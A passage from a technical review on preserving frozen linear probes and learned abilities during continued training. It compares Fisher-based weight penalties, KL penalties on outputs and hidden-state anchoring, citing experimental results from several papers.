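Basing the penalty on the probe's loss rather than its score would give the least protection to the examples on which the probe works best. For a probe that outputs a probability p, the derivative of the usual loss with respect to the score is p − y, where y is 1 for a positive example and 0 for a negative one. An example that the probe classifies correctly with 99% confidence would therefore contribute only 0.01² = 0.0001 times as much importance as it would if the penalty preserved the score.

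Either version would also leave much of the model unconstrained. A probe at layer 15 depends only on the weights up to that layer, so all later weights would have zero importance, and further training could change them in ways that alter how the model uses the concept.

### Confident predictions and vanishing importance

Ordinary EWC has the same problem with confident predictions. Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, traced it through the last layer of a classifier. Let z_k be the network's raw score for class k, p_k the resulting probability, and y_k equal to 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The importance of the weights w_k that produce z_k is

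F(w_k) = average of (p_k − y_k)² × (∂z_k/∂w_k)²

When the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.6, the first factor is 0.16 for that class. At 0.99 it is 0.0001, or 1,600 times smaller. EWC computes importance after training on the old task, when most predictions are confident and correct, so it only weakly protects the weights that produce those predictions.

Liu and Chang's fix, EWC-DR, reverses the sign of every score z_k while computing importance. The correct class then gets a probability near 0 instead of 1, so its factor (p_k − y_k)² is close to 1. Training on the new task uses the original scores. Liu and Chang tested the method on image classifiers that learned new classes in stages without access to old images. The table gives the percentage accuracy over all classes after the last stage.

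| Images | Stages | EWC | EWC-DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 50 classes, then 10 steps of 5 | 11.5 | 44.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20 equal tasks | 5.5 | 18.0 |
| ImageNet-Subset | 50 classes, then 10 steps of 5 | 5.8 | 58.9 |
| ImageNet-Subset | 20 equal tasks | 5.3 | 17.2 |

They also trained an image-and-text model on four tasks in a row. By the end, accuracy on the second task had fallen from 72.9% to 52.1% with EWC, but only from 72.8% to 66.5% with EWC-DR. The model learned the last task equally well with either method.

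The size of these gains depends partly on how one computes the Fisher information. The factor (p_k − y_k)² comes from the "empirical" Fisher, which uses the correct label for each example. The definition above instead draws the label from the model's own probabilities, which makes the average factor p(1 − p). This also shrinks as confidence grows, but at a probability of 0.99 it is 0.0099, which is 99 times the empirical factor of 0.0001. According to *Three scenarios for continual learning* (2019), the original EWC used this "true" Fisher.

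Liu and Chang built their comparison on the software library PyCIL. Van de Ven points out that PyCIL's EWC code sums the gradients of a whole batch before squaring them. In his tests on a sequence of five small image tasks, this shortcut reached 83.4% accuracy, compared with 84.9% for the exact Fisher and 69.5% without EWC. But on an easier benchmark, the shortcut needed a penalty strength λ orders of magnitude larger than the exact version, so a λ copied from another implementation can make EWC look much worse than it is.

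Wiest found further reason for caution when he compared the methods on ImageNet-R, a set of artistic renderings of objects, using a vision transformer. EWC-DR reached 56.9%, compared with 59.8% for plain EWC, and the two tied on a sequence of language tasks. Wiest argues that vanishing importance isn't specific to classification, because EWC weights every old example by the squared size of its loss gradient at the output. His version of EWC divides out this factor. It beat plain EWC by 2.0 percentage points on held-out ImageNet-R data (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 3.1) but brought no clear gain on language tasks.

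The same weighting gives mislabelled examples too much influence, because their loss gradients are large. When Wiest flipped 5% of the labels in a small classification problem, those examples accounted for 78% of the total importance under EWC and 5% under his version. Both corrections still calculate importance from the model's outputs, so neither would protect a concept that the outputs don't depend on.

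### Weights that move together

Keeping only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix also discards information about how changes to different weights combine. For example, suppose a network has the input x = 1, the hidden value h = w₁x and the output w₂h, and both weights start at 1. If the output is the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1, all four entries of the Fisher matrix are 1, and the penalties at λ = 1 are as follows.

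| New weights | Hidden value | Output | Full Fisher penalty | Diagonal penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ = 1.1, w₂ = 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.21 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| w₁ = 1.1, w₂ = 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.01 |

Unlike its diagonal, the full Fisher matrix distinguishes a harmful change to the output from a nearly harmless one. The hidden value changes by 10% in both cases, but only the diagonal version penalises both. A more accurate Fisher matrix can therefore preserve outputs better but hidden states worse.

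Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models*, found that the diagonal misses nearly everything in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. When the noise is strong, the gradients from different examples all point in nearly the same direction or its opposite. The Fisher matrix is then approximately c μμᵀ, where μ is the average gradient and c is a scale factor. Such a matrix has rank 1, meaning that it penalises movement along one direction only. In a model small enough to compute the full matrix, the diagonal approximation had a relative error near 100% at every noise level. The rank-1 penalty costs no more to compute:

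(λ/2) c (μ · (θ − θ*))²

They trained a model on 20 groups of ImageNet classes in turn and measured image quality by FID, a distance between generated and real images (lower is better). Every method in this table except the last also trained the model to match its predecessor's outputs on images the predecessor had generated.

| Method | Final FID | Average rise in FID after learning a group |
|---|---|---|
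| Output matching alone | 69.0 | 46.2 |
| With diagonal EWC | 73.8 | 25.8 |
| With rank-1 EWC | 48.5 | 15.2 |
| Training on all classes at once | 11.7 | – |

Without output matching, rank-1 EWC ended at 74.3, with an average rise of 41.3. Wang and colleagues explain that EWC assumes there are weights near the old ones that suit both tasks, but in large networks the solutions for separate tasks may lie in regions that don't overlap. These results concern generated images, not internal representations. The rank-1 penalty doesn't restrict weight changes perpendicular to μ, so it should let the hidden states move more than the diagonal penalty does.

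### Results in language models

Tests of EWC on language models have mostly measured task performance, so they test whether it preserves abilities rather than whether a frozen probe still works. *GAIN* (2026) tested the trade-off by training GPT-2 Large with LoRA on a series of text domains, estimating the Fisher information from 64 sequences after each domain.

| λ | Change in prediction error on new domains | Forgetting of earlier domains (negative means improvement) |
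|---|---|---|
| No EWC | −24.3% | +11.7% |
| 1,000 | −24.1% | +3.3% |
| 10,000 | −21.5% | −5.3% |
| 100,000 | −14.7% | −11.7% |

At the lowest setting of λ, EWC removed most of the forgetting with almost no drawback. These values of λ may not suit another model, because the scale of the Fisher information varies between models. *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (2026) keeps one running total of Fisher information over all past tasks and rescales each new contribution to the average size of the first. Rescaling to an average of one instead would have changed the effective strength of λ by several orders of magnitude.

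EWC did far worse at preserving general skills in Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Stability-Plasticity Balance via Singular-Vector Selection in LLM Continual Learning*. They updated all the weights of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on eight tasks in sequence, using three different task orders. For all twelve combinations of model and task order, training with EWC gave a score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, within 2.7 percentage points of the score from training without protection, sometimes higher and sometimes lower. In one order, Llama3-8B finished at 3.3% with EWC and 2.9% without it, whereas LoRA without EWC left it at 44.2%.

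The reference data probably explain part of this failure. Wang and colleagues treated the original pretraining data as unavailable, as they usually are when fine-tuning a released model, so they estimated Fisher information from other tasks, which may not identify the weights that matter for school mathematics. A concept probe could fail for the same reason if the model rarely needed the concept to process the reference data. A strong enough EWC penalty can nearly freeze the representations of image networks, but a penalty weak enough to allow learning mainly protects what the model's outputs on the reference data depend on.

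## Does a KL penalty on outputs keep the internals in place?

EWC approximates a penalty on changes in the model's outputs. Developers can also apply such a penalty directly by running the reference checkpoint alongside the current model and penalising the KL divergence between their predictions. This does not directly constrain hidden states, but trained models whose outputs stay close tend to keep more similar representations.

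### The two directions of KL

Let p₀ be the reference checkpoint's probabilities for the next token and p the current model's. Then

KL(p₀ ‖ p) = Σ p₀(y) ln[p₀(y) / p(y)]

where the sum runs over all tokens y. The result is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Swapping them gives KL(p ‖ p₀), which weights the log ratios by the current model's probabilities and usually has a different value.

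Suppose there are only three tokens, "yes", "no" and "maybe", and the reference checkpoint gives them probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01. After further training, the model almost never says "no", and its probabilities are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. Then

KL(p₀ ‖ p) = 0.50 ln(0.50/0.98) + 0.49 ln(0.49/0.01) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.01) = −0.34 + 1.91 + 0 = 1.57

The table compares this with a model that has instead started to say "maybe".

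| Change | New probabilities | KL(p₀ ‖ p) | KL(p ‖ p₀) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops saying "no" | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.57 | 0.62 |
| Starts saying "maybe" | 0.30, 0.29, 0.41 | 0.48 | 1.22 |

KL(p₀ ‖ p) rises more when the model stops doing something the reference checkpoint often did, and KL(p ‖ p₀) rises more when the model starts doing something the checkpoint rarely did. *Drift-Constrained Optimization* (2026) measures drift by KL(p₀ ‖ p) because the goal is to avoid losing existing capabilities.

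Learning without Forgetting (Li and Hoiem, 2017), a method for image classifiers, also uses this direction. The old network first predicts old-task labels for the new task's images, so the method needs no images from the old task. Training then penalises the new network for departing from those predictions, which amounts to minimising KL(p₀ ‖ p) after flattening both distributions.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a language model to write responses that score highly under a model of human preferences. It normally uses the other direction. In the general form that Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, give for reinforcement learning, training maximises

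average reward − β · KL(p ‖ p₀)

Here p and p₀ are probabilities of whole responses, and β plays the role of λ. The penalty discourages the model from exploiting errors in the reward with text that the reference checkpoint would almost never produce. This direction is also convenient to estimate, because KL(p ‖ p₀) is an average over the current model's responses, which reinforcement learning already samples.

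### Equal outputs, different hidden states

Take two layers with nothing nonlinear between them, so that the hidden state is h = W₁x and the output is W₂h. For any invertible matrix Q, replace W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹. Then

(W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁)x = W₂W₁x

The output is the same for every input, so KL is zero in both directions. But the hidden state is now Qh.

For example, a probe along (1, 0) reads 2 from the hidden state (2, 0). If Q rotates the state by 90 degrees to (0, 2), the probe reads 0. If the output weights were (3, 1) before the rotation, the output was 3 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 6. The compensated weights are (−1, 3), and the output is still −1 × 0 + 3 × 2 = 6. Q can also rescale the state. If it shrinks the first coordinate to a hundredth of its size, the probe reads 0.02. A KL penalty of any strength would discourage neither change, because the compensated weights keep the outputs the same.

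A transformer has less freedom than this because its layers share a residual stream, a running vector that each layer reads and adds to. *ARO* (2026) explains that rotating the stream without changing the outputs requires rotating every matrix that reads from or writes to it. Stretching the stream generally changes the outputs even if those matrices are adjusted to match, because the model repeatedly normalises the stream. RMSNorm, a common normalisation step, divides a vector by its root-mean-square size, which changes under a stretch but not a rotation. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) shows that LayerNorm, the older alternative, reduces to RMSNorm once neighbouring layers absorb its centring and scaling.

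*Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) considers a narrower set of changes to the residual stream, those that only reorder its coordinates and flip their signs. It proves that these changes do not affect the activations of neurons in the feed-forward blocks (the part of each layer that processes every token separately). Those neurons can also be reordered among themselves, independently of the stream. A probe on the residual stream can therefore fail while a list of important neurons still works, or the reverse.

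Freezing the output layer further restricts how the internals can change. This layer holds one vector per token and scores each token by the dot product of its vector with the final hidden state. By Lee and Kondor's theorem, two models with identical outputs have final hidden states related by an invertible map. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) gives a version in which the two sets of token vectors determine this map if the vectors are varied enough to span the whole space. If both models use the same token vectors, the map is the identity, so their final hidden states must be equal. A frozen output layer therefore rules out a rotation of the whole residual stream, because that would rotate the final state too.

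Earlier layers can still change in ways that later layers undo. If layer 10 adds a vector to the residual stream, layer 20 subtracts it, and the layers between are unaffected by it, the model's outputs stay the same, but the output of a probe at layer 15 may change.

The theorem also requires exactly equal outputs, whereas a KL penalty only makes the difference small. Nielsen and colleagues proved that, for any positive threshold, two models can have a KL below it even though no linear map can match their final hidden states. In their construction, both models assign nearly all probability to the same answer but arrange the hidden states for the various answers differently. KL gives almost no weight to the improbable answers, where the models differ.

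That construction changes the output layer, but even when the layer is frozen, a KL penalty constrains the hidden state less if predictions are confident. Suppose there are only two tokens, one whose score is the first number of the hidden state and one whose score is always 0. Moving the state from (10, 0) to (20, 0) doubles its length but raises the first token's probability from 0.99995 to almost exactly 1, so KL(p₀ ‖ p) is only about 0.0004. This resembles the vanishing importance that Liu and Chang found in EWC.

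Nielsen and colleagues also define a distance based on how differences between log-probabilities vary, which is sensitive to changes among improbable answers. If two models are within ε by this measure, the dissimilarity of their representations is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions, this bound is useful only if ε is tiny.

### A walk among equivalent networks

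*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) describes every pair of weight matrices that lets a two-layer linear network solve a given task with the lowest possible error. In general, the hidden states in these solutions can take almost any arrangement. One network in the paper learned to place items in a hierarchy while its hidden states for those items formed the shape of an elephant.

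They then fitted a linear decoder, the equivalent of a frozen probe, to the networks' hidden states and let the networks drift at random among solutions that produce the same outputs. The decoder's error soon rose sharply.

If a network keeps its weights as small as the task allows, its possible hidden representations are more constrained and differ only by rotations and reflections. CKA would then stay at 1 throughout the walk, but a frozen decoder could still fail.

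Braun and colleagues proved that networks robust to random noise in their weights must have small hidden states and output weights, which again fixes the similarities between hidden states. Neither robustness to input noise nor good performance on new data has this effect. Training that favours small weights might therefore stabilise these similarities, but it wouldn't stop the hidden states from rotating.

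Fewer weight changes leave the outputs exactly the same in a nonlinear network than in a linear one. In a ReLU network, the options include reordering neurons, duplicating them, or multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number. In a network that classified handwritten digits, such exact changes were enough to make the classes no longer visible in the pattern of similarities between hidden states. When Braun and colleagues required only that the predicted labels stay the same on the training images, they could rearrange the hidden states of 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants.

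These results show what output matching permits, but Braun and colleagues leave open which solutions training reaches in practice. The task loss and the KL penalty both depend only on outputs, so neither has a slope in a direction that keeps all outputs the same, and neither directly pushes gradient descent that way. In practice, hidden states move because the model is learning to give new outputs on new material, and experiments are needed to measure how far they move.

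### Output closeness and forgetting

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) asked why reinforcement learning makes models forget less than supervised fine-tuning does. They trained a 3-billion-parameter chat model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. For each task they trained many versions with different settings and tested them on unrelated skills. At the same accuracy on the new task, the models trained with reinforcement learning had kept more of their old abilities, even though their training included no KL penalty.

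To find out why, they built a small image task that they could run hundreds of times. A network was shown a handwritten digit and had to answer with any digit of the same parity. They first pretrained it on this task, with labels drawn at random from the five correct digits, and on recognising clothes. They then fine-tuned it on digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothes. One set of supervised labels mapped every even digit to 0 and every odd digit to 1, so the network had to stop giving most of the correct answers it had learned. Reinforcement learning rewarded any correct digit, so the network could keep giving all of them.

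Shenfeld and colleagues fitted a separate curve to predict forgetting from each of several measures of change. R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that a curve explains.

| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL(p₀ ‖ p) on the new task | 0.96 |
| KL(p ‖ p₀) on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation (another distance between outputs) on the new task | 0.80 |
| Weight change, weighted by Fisher information | 0.58 |
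| Squared-distance change in hidden states | 0.55 |
| Plain sum of weight changes | 0.34 |

The same KL measure had an R² of 0.71 in the language models. An intervention in the image task also tested the link. Supervised training on labels calculated to give perfect accuracy with the least KL from the original network caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. This makes it more likely that the outputs a model learns to give affect forgetting, and that KL isn't merely a by-product of it.

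These results favour output anchors for preserving abilities. They are more ambiguous about readability, because the change in hidden states predicted forgetting poorly, so a model that forgets little may still have hidden states that no longer fit a frozen probe.

Shenfeld and colleagues found that the language models that forgot more also changed more in their geometry. They compared hidden representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs before and after training, using a variant of CKA that considers only each paragraph's nearest neighbours. Similarity to the original model was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning, at similar accuracy on the new task. But this score, like CKA, doesn't change when the representations are rotated, so even 0.94 doesn't guarantee that a probe trained on the original model still works.

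These reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty, so they don't show that adding one would help. Chen and colleagues trained Llama and Qwen models with and without one (β = 0.05 or 0). The penalty made little difference to the trade-off between learning and forgetting, except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions. They attribute the advantage of reinforcement learning to training the model on its own current responses. Supervised fine-tuning also caused much less forgetting when they regenerated its training data from the current model at the start of each epoch (a pass through the data).

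The penalty has more drift to limit in ordinary supervised fine-tuning, where the training examples come from a source other than the model itself. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two 3-billion-parameter chat models on mathematics and programming, using KL penalties of different strengths. They then compared 112 scores, covering areas such as refusal, truthfulness and bias, with those of the original models.

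| Penalty strength β | Average change in score (percentage points) | Scores that clearly changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.68 | 32 |
| 0.05 | 4.26 | 33 |
| 0.10 | 3.80 | 27 |
| 0.50 | 2.29 | 13 |

The penalty also undid some changes for the better, since it pulls the model back towards the reference checkpoint either way.

Elcock and colleagues then examined the models' internal directions for seven concepts, including refusal, power-seeking and sycophancy (agreeing with users against the evidence). Supervised fine-tuning weakened the separation between aligned and misaligned behaviour, and the KL penalty partly prevented this. Across the concepts, changes in the representations correlated strongly with changes in behaviour, at up to 0.95. These results are the most direct evidence that an output penalty also protects readable concepts to some degree.

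However, the correlation did not hold at every stage of training. Without a penalty, some behaviours, such as sycophancy, worsened early and then partly recovered, while the hidden states kept moving further from the original ones.

### Outputs or circuits?

A model can forget less than another despite having a larger KL from the original model, which suggests that outputs alone do not determine what a model retains. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions, then trained the fine-tuned model further with reinforcement learning. The final model retained more of its earlier skills than the fine-tuned one, although its outputs on tests of those skills had moved further from the original model's, as measured by KL(p₀ ‖ p).

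They looked for an explanation in circuits, the sets of components that carry out a task. They changed one detail in chemistry questions, such as the molecule, and recorded the attention heads' activations on both versions. They then learned which heads they had to switch from one version's activations to the other's to get the other version's answer, keeping the set as small as possible. They ran this search separately on each model and found the following circuits.

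| Model | Heads in circuit | Share of the original circuit's heads that remain | Share expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 297 | – | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | about 265 | 52% | 46% |
| Followed by reinforcement learning | about 296 | 68% | 51% |

The last column isn't from the paper but follows from the circuit sizes. The original circuit contains 51.6% of all heads, which implies a total of 576. A random set of 265 heads would include 46% of any other set on average. The overlap with the original circuit was therefore only slightly above chance after supervised training, but well above chance after reinforcement learning. Allowing for chance strengthens this contrast, but it also means that a figure such as "52% preserved" greatly overstates how much of the circuit survived.

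Retention tracked circuit preservation rather than KL in this experiment, but the experiment compared only two models, and many other properties would rank them in the same order. The circuits were also identified using questions from the new task, chemistry, while the retention tests covered common sense, factual accuracy, instruction-following and programming. Showing that preserved circuits explain preserved skills would require finding the circuits for those skills. Running the search twice on the unchanged model would also help show how much the circuits vary between runs.

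The result also doesn't directly contradict *RL's Razor*, because Shenfeld and colleagues measured KL on the new task, while Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured it on the old ones. For an anchor, the choice of inputs matters at least as much as the direction of KL. Even if the circuits are preserved, a frozen probe may fail, because the same heads can write a concept along a new direction. In the earlier comparison of anchors on outputs, weights and attention patterns, stable accuracy could likewise hide changes in attention.

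### Which inputs the penalty must cover

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, proved a limit on how much a model can forget. Let J₀ be the reference checkpoint's average reward on an old task and J the current model's. Then

|J₀ − J| ≤ B √(H · D / 2)

B is the difference between the highest and lowest possible rewards, and H is the maximum number of tokens in a response. D is the average per-token KL(p₀ ‖ p), measured on prompts from the old task and on partial responses that the reference checkpoint wrote. The partial responses matter because a language model's prediction of each token depends on the tokens before it, so two models that agree on the first token may still disagree on the fiftieth.

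With a reward of 0 or 1 and responses of up to 100 tokens, a D of 0.0002 limits the change in average reward to √(50 × 0.0002) = 0.1, or ten percentage points. At 0.02 the limit is 1, which is no restriction because the average reward can't change by more than that anyway. A small D rules out a lot of forgetting, but a large D doesn't imply it, since the model may be using different wording that earns the same reward. This is one way a model could retain more skills at a larger KL, as in the circuit experiment.

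Reinforcement learning usually applies its penalty to prompts from the current task instead, which gives no such guarantee unless those prompts resemble the old ones. Luo, Wang and colleagues tested this on models that process images and text, trained on five tasks in sequence, from medical questions to financial charts. They compared two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, GRPO and GSPO, with their own method, CPO, which penalises changes to the weights that moved most during earlier tasks. The table gives average accuracy for the 4-billion-parameter model.

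| Method | Right after learning each task | After all five tasks | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 59.34% | 48.46% | 10.88 |
| GRPO with KL on the current task | 58.67% | 52.15% | 6.52 |
| GSPO | 70.07% | 55.93% | 14.14 |
| CPO | 69.73% | 67.32% | 2.41 |

The paper concludes that a KL penalty on the current task limits learning without reliably improving retention, since it brought no consistent gain across three model sizes. In this model, though, the penalty removed 40% of the loss and lowered initial accuracy by less than one point. This result fits Shenfeld and colleagues' findings better than the paper's title suggests. KL on new material can be a useful proxy for forgetting, even though it guarantees nothing about old material.

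Old prompts are not enough to preserve an ability that the reference checkpoint didn't yet have. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) found that models can lose solutions they discovered earlier in the same reinforcement learning run, even though the set of training problems never changes. A KL penalty towards the starting model can't specifically protect these solutions, because that model rarely or never produced them.

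The penalty's success therefore depended on what the starting model could do. On programming problems, the starting models solved 81% to 86% at least once in 64 attempts. A strong penalty preserved most of this ability but sharply limited improvement. On competition mathematics, where the starting models solved 60% to 77%, models trained with the penalty learned less and forgot more than models that kept training on their own stored correct answers.

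Shen and colleagues point out that training on stored answers is equivalent to minimising a KL divergence, with the collection of past successes as the reference instead of a checkpoint. This collection grows as the model learns. It protects only correct answers, so the model can still change how it fails, whereas the usual penalty constrains the whole output distribution.

The choice of inputs matters in the same way when the goal is to keep a concept readable. In the earlier example of a toxic quotation in a harassment report, a KL penalty at the next token would do little to preserve the model's representation of toxicity. Adding prompts that ask whether the quotation is toxic would make the outputs depend on the concept. The penalty would then discourage the model from losing the distinction between toxic and non-toxic quotations on those prompts, but the model could still move that distinction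 to a direction that the old probe doesn't measure.

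## How are hidden states tied directly to a reference model?

A penalty on the hidden states directly discourages a model from moving a concept away from the direction an old probe reads. The technique comes from knowledge distillation, in which a "student" network learns to imitate a "teacher". Here the teacher is the reference checkpoint, and the student starts as an exact copy of it.

### Three ways to measure the distance

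The penalty applies at chosen layers and token positions. Because the reference checkpoint never changes, the developer can run the anchor inputs through it once and store the results. Each training step then needs only one extra pass, through the current model. *Attention Sensitivity Is Not Enough* anchored attention patterns this way. The stored values for 500 prompts took up about 370 megabytes, and the extra pass made each training step about 25% slower.

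Let h be a current hidden state and h₀ its counterpart in the reference checkpoint. The usual penalty is the squared distance, ‖h − h₀‖², which is zero only if the two vectors are identical. The cosine loss is 1 − c, where c is the cosine of the angle between h and h₀, so it ignores length. Another option is to compare the relations between inputs. For every pair of anchor inputs i and j, the loss is

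(cos(hᵢ, hⱼ) − cos(h₀ᵢ, h₀ⱼ))²

This pairwise loss ignores length too and, like CKA, any rotation of all the hidden states together.

For example, suppose two anchor inputs have reference states (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a frozen probe outputs the first number of each state, giving scores of 1 and 0. The table gives the average of each loss after three possible changes.

| New states | Squared distance | Cosine loss | Pairwise loss | New probe scores |
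|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both double in length: (2, 0) and (0, 2) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 and 0 |
| Both turn clockwise by 90 degrees: (0, −1) and (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 and 1 |
| Only the first turns: (0, 1) and (0, 1) | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 and 0 |

The second change reverses the probe's classifications without affecting the pairwise loss. The pairwise loss therefore suits a developer who plans to refit the probe and only wants the inputs to remain distinguishable. The cosine loss preserves the sign of a probe's score but not its size, so it protects a probe with a threshold of zero better than one with a higher threshold.

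### Splitting drift into length and direction

Wu (2026), in *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*, gives an identity that connects the squared distance with the cosine. If ρ is the ratio of the new length to the old one, then

‖h − h₀‖² / ‖h₀‖² = (ρ − 1)² + 2ρ(1 − c)

Expanding the square on the left gives ρ² + 1 − 2ρc, which equals the right-hand side. The first term on the right is the change in length and the second is the change in direction. With ρ = 1.1 and c = 0.95, the terms are 0.01 and 0.11, so the squared drift is 0.12 and the relative drift is √0.12, or about 35%. Most of this drift comes from the change in direction, even though a cosine of 0.95 is close to 1.

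To combine many inputs, Wu divides the total squared drift by the total squared length of the hidden-state vectors, so inputs with longer vectors count for more. Wu trained a 48-layer model on seven tasks in sequence without an anchor, then compared its hidden states on general mathematics text with the original model's. By this measure, the relative drift was 97% with a single LoRA adapter for all the tasks, and 64% when each task had its own adapter, which Wu then merged into the weights.

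How much drift a probe can tolerate depends on the drift's direction. Wu shows that with a frozen output layer, the gap between two tokens' scores changes by exactly the dot product of the drift and the difference between the tokens' vectors. Likewise, a linear probe with weights w changes its score by w · Δh, where Δh is the drift. Suppose w has length 1, the hidden state has length 10 and the probe's score is 2 above the threshold. A relative drift below 20% can't reverse the classification. A drift of 35% has length 3.5 and could reverse it, but only with a component of more than 2 against w. If the drift pointed in a random direction among 4,096 dimensions, its typical component along w would be only about 3.5/√4096, or 0.05. The size of the drift therefore limits how much a probe's score can change but doesn't predict the actual change well.

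### Choosing layers and anchor inputs

Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023) introduced an early anchor of this kind, LDIFS, in *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*. They applied it to CLIP, a model that maps images and captions to vectors in the same space. They fine-tuned the image half on one classification task at a time and used that task's training images as anchor inputs. The penalty covered all token positions at five evenly spaced points in the network. At each point, they joined the token vectors into one vector of 38,400 numbers, scaled it to length one and took the squared distance from its counterpart in the original model. For vectors of length one, the identity above reduces to 2(1 − c), so LDIFS is effectively a cosine loss.

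CLIP also provides a test of frozen probes. Its text half turns class names into vectors, and the model assigns an image to the class whose vector best matches the image's own. These three training methods left the text half unchanged, so the class vectors acted as frozen probes on the image half. Mukhoti and colleagues also fitted new linear probes after training. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, on eight datasets other than the one used for fine-tuning. The averages for the frozen probes were calculated from the paper's results for each dataset.

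| Fine-tuned on | Frozen, no anchor | Frozen, L2 on weights | Frozen, LDIFS | Refit, no anchor | Refit, L2 on weights | Refit, LDIFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car models | −4.8 | −1.5 | −0.6 | −1.6 | −1.1 | −0.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | −13.9 | +0.8 | +0.1 | −1.6 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | −8.6 | −0.3 | −1.0 | −1.0 | +0.7 | +0.8 |
| Textures | −11.4 | −12.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −3.7 | +0.2 |
| Satellite images | −14.9 | −3.3 | +1.6 | −5.7 | −2.6 | +0.9 |

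Without an anchor, the frozen classifiers lost roughly three to nine times as much accuracy as the refit probes. With LDIFS, both stayed close to their original accuracy on average, and the model learned each new task about as well as it did without an anchor. This is good evidence that anchoring hidden states can keep existing classifiers working, at least in an image model. The weight anchor did as well as LDIFS on the two CIFAR datasets but failed on textures.

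However, a large failure doesn't show up in the averages. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, which has ten broad classes such as cats and trucks, the frozen classifier for car models lost 13.8 points even with LDIFS, while a refit probe gained 0.5. The network could still tell car models apart, but the features it used had changed, so the frozen classifier no longer fit them as well. The anchor probably did little to preserve those features because CIFAR-10 doesn't require telling one car model from another.

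Mukhoti and colleagues conclude that anchoring on the fine-tuning data alone can be enough. When they anchored on satellite images, the model's features also stayed close to the originals on photographs and traffic signs. The result for car models shows that this isn't always enough for a frozen reader. Wu likewise found that forgetting of a task followed drift on that task's own inputs (rank correlation 0.85 in one model and 0.71 in another), not drift on general text. To keep a harmfulness probe working, the anchor inputs should therefore include harmful requests and similar harmless ones.

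The choice of layer also matters. When Mukhoti and colleagues anchored only the last layer while training on satellite images, refit probes did worse on other datasets, and the features at the five points moved further from the originals. Earlier layers can drift if later ones cancel the effect, as with an output anchor, so a probe at layer 15 needs an anchor at that layer.

Anchoring several layers also preserved more than anchoring outputs when Mukhoti and colleagues trained CLIP on house numbers, CIFAR-10 and aerial photographs in turn. On six other datasets, the average accuracy of refit probes fell by 4.2 points with Learning without Forgetting, the output anchor described earlier, but rose by 0.1 points with LDIFS.

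### How strong, and how strict?

In *GeRe*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) compared several penalties for language models, using the same 1,000 anchor inputs, which were randomly chosen texts of the kind used in pretraining. They stored the final-layer hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B on these texts, then trained all the model's weights on 15 language tasks in sequence, such as judging the sentiment of reviews. The table gives final scores on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, and average accuracy on the 15 tasks. The original model scored 66.5 on MMLU, and training on all 15 tasks at once gave an average accuracy of 81.0.

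| Use of the 1,000 texts | MMLU | 15 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.3 | 37.5 |
| Ordinary training on the texts | 50.5 | 39.3 |
| The same, plus KL on outputs | 51.0 | 42.0 |
| The same, plus squared distance, weight 1 | 55.0 | 67.5 |
| The same, plus squared distance, weight 100 | 60.7 | 72.6 |
| The same, plus a threshold loss, weight 100 | 60.7 | 74.1 |

Penalising hidden states worked much better than penalising outputs, even though the output layer takes the final hidden state as its input. Zhang and colleagues explain that the most likely tokens dominate the output probabilities, while hidden states preserve finer detail. In the earlier example of a confident prediction, the change that produced a KL of only 0.0004 has a squared distance of 100. Zhang and colleagues tested only one weight for the KL penalty, so a poor choice of weight may explain part of the gap.

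The threshold loss is a looser version of the squared distance. For each coordinate of the hidden state, Zhang and colleagues calculated the mean and standard deviation over the 1,000 texts. They classed each value as high (more than one standard deviation above the mean), low (more than one below) or in between. The penalty applies only when a value leaves its original class. If a coordinate has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a value of 3 can fall to any value above 1 without penalty.

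This tolerance helped the model learn new tasks, but it could harm a frozen probe. A probe that relies on that coordinate would lose two thirds of the coordinate's contribution to its score while the penalty stayed at zero. Zhang and colleagues measured abilities and didn't test probes, so the best loss in their table isn't necessarily the best for readability.

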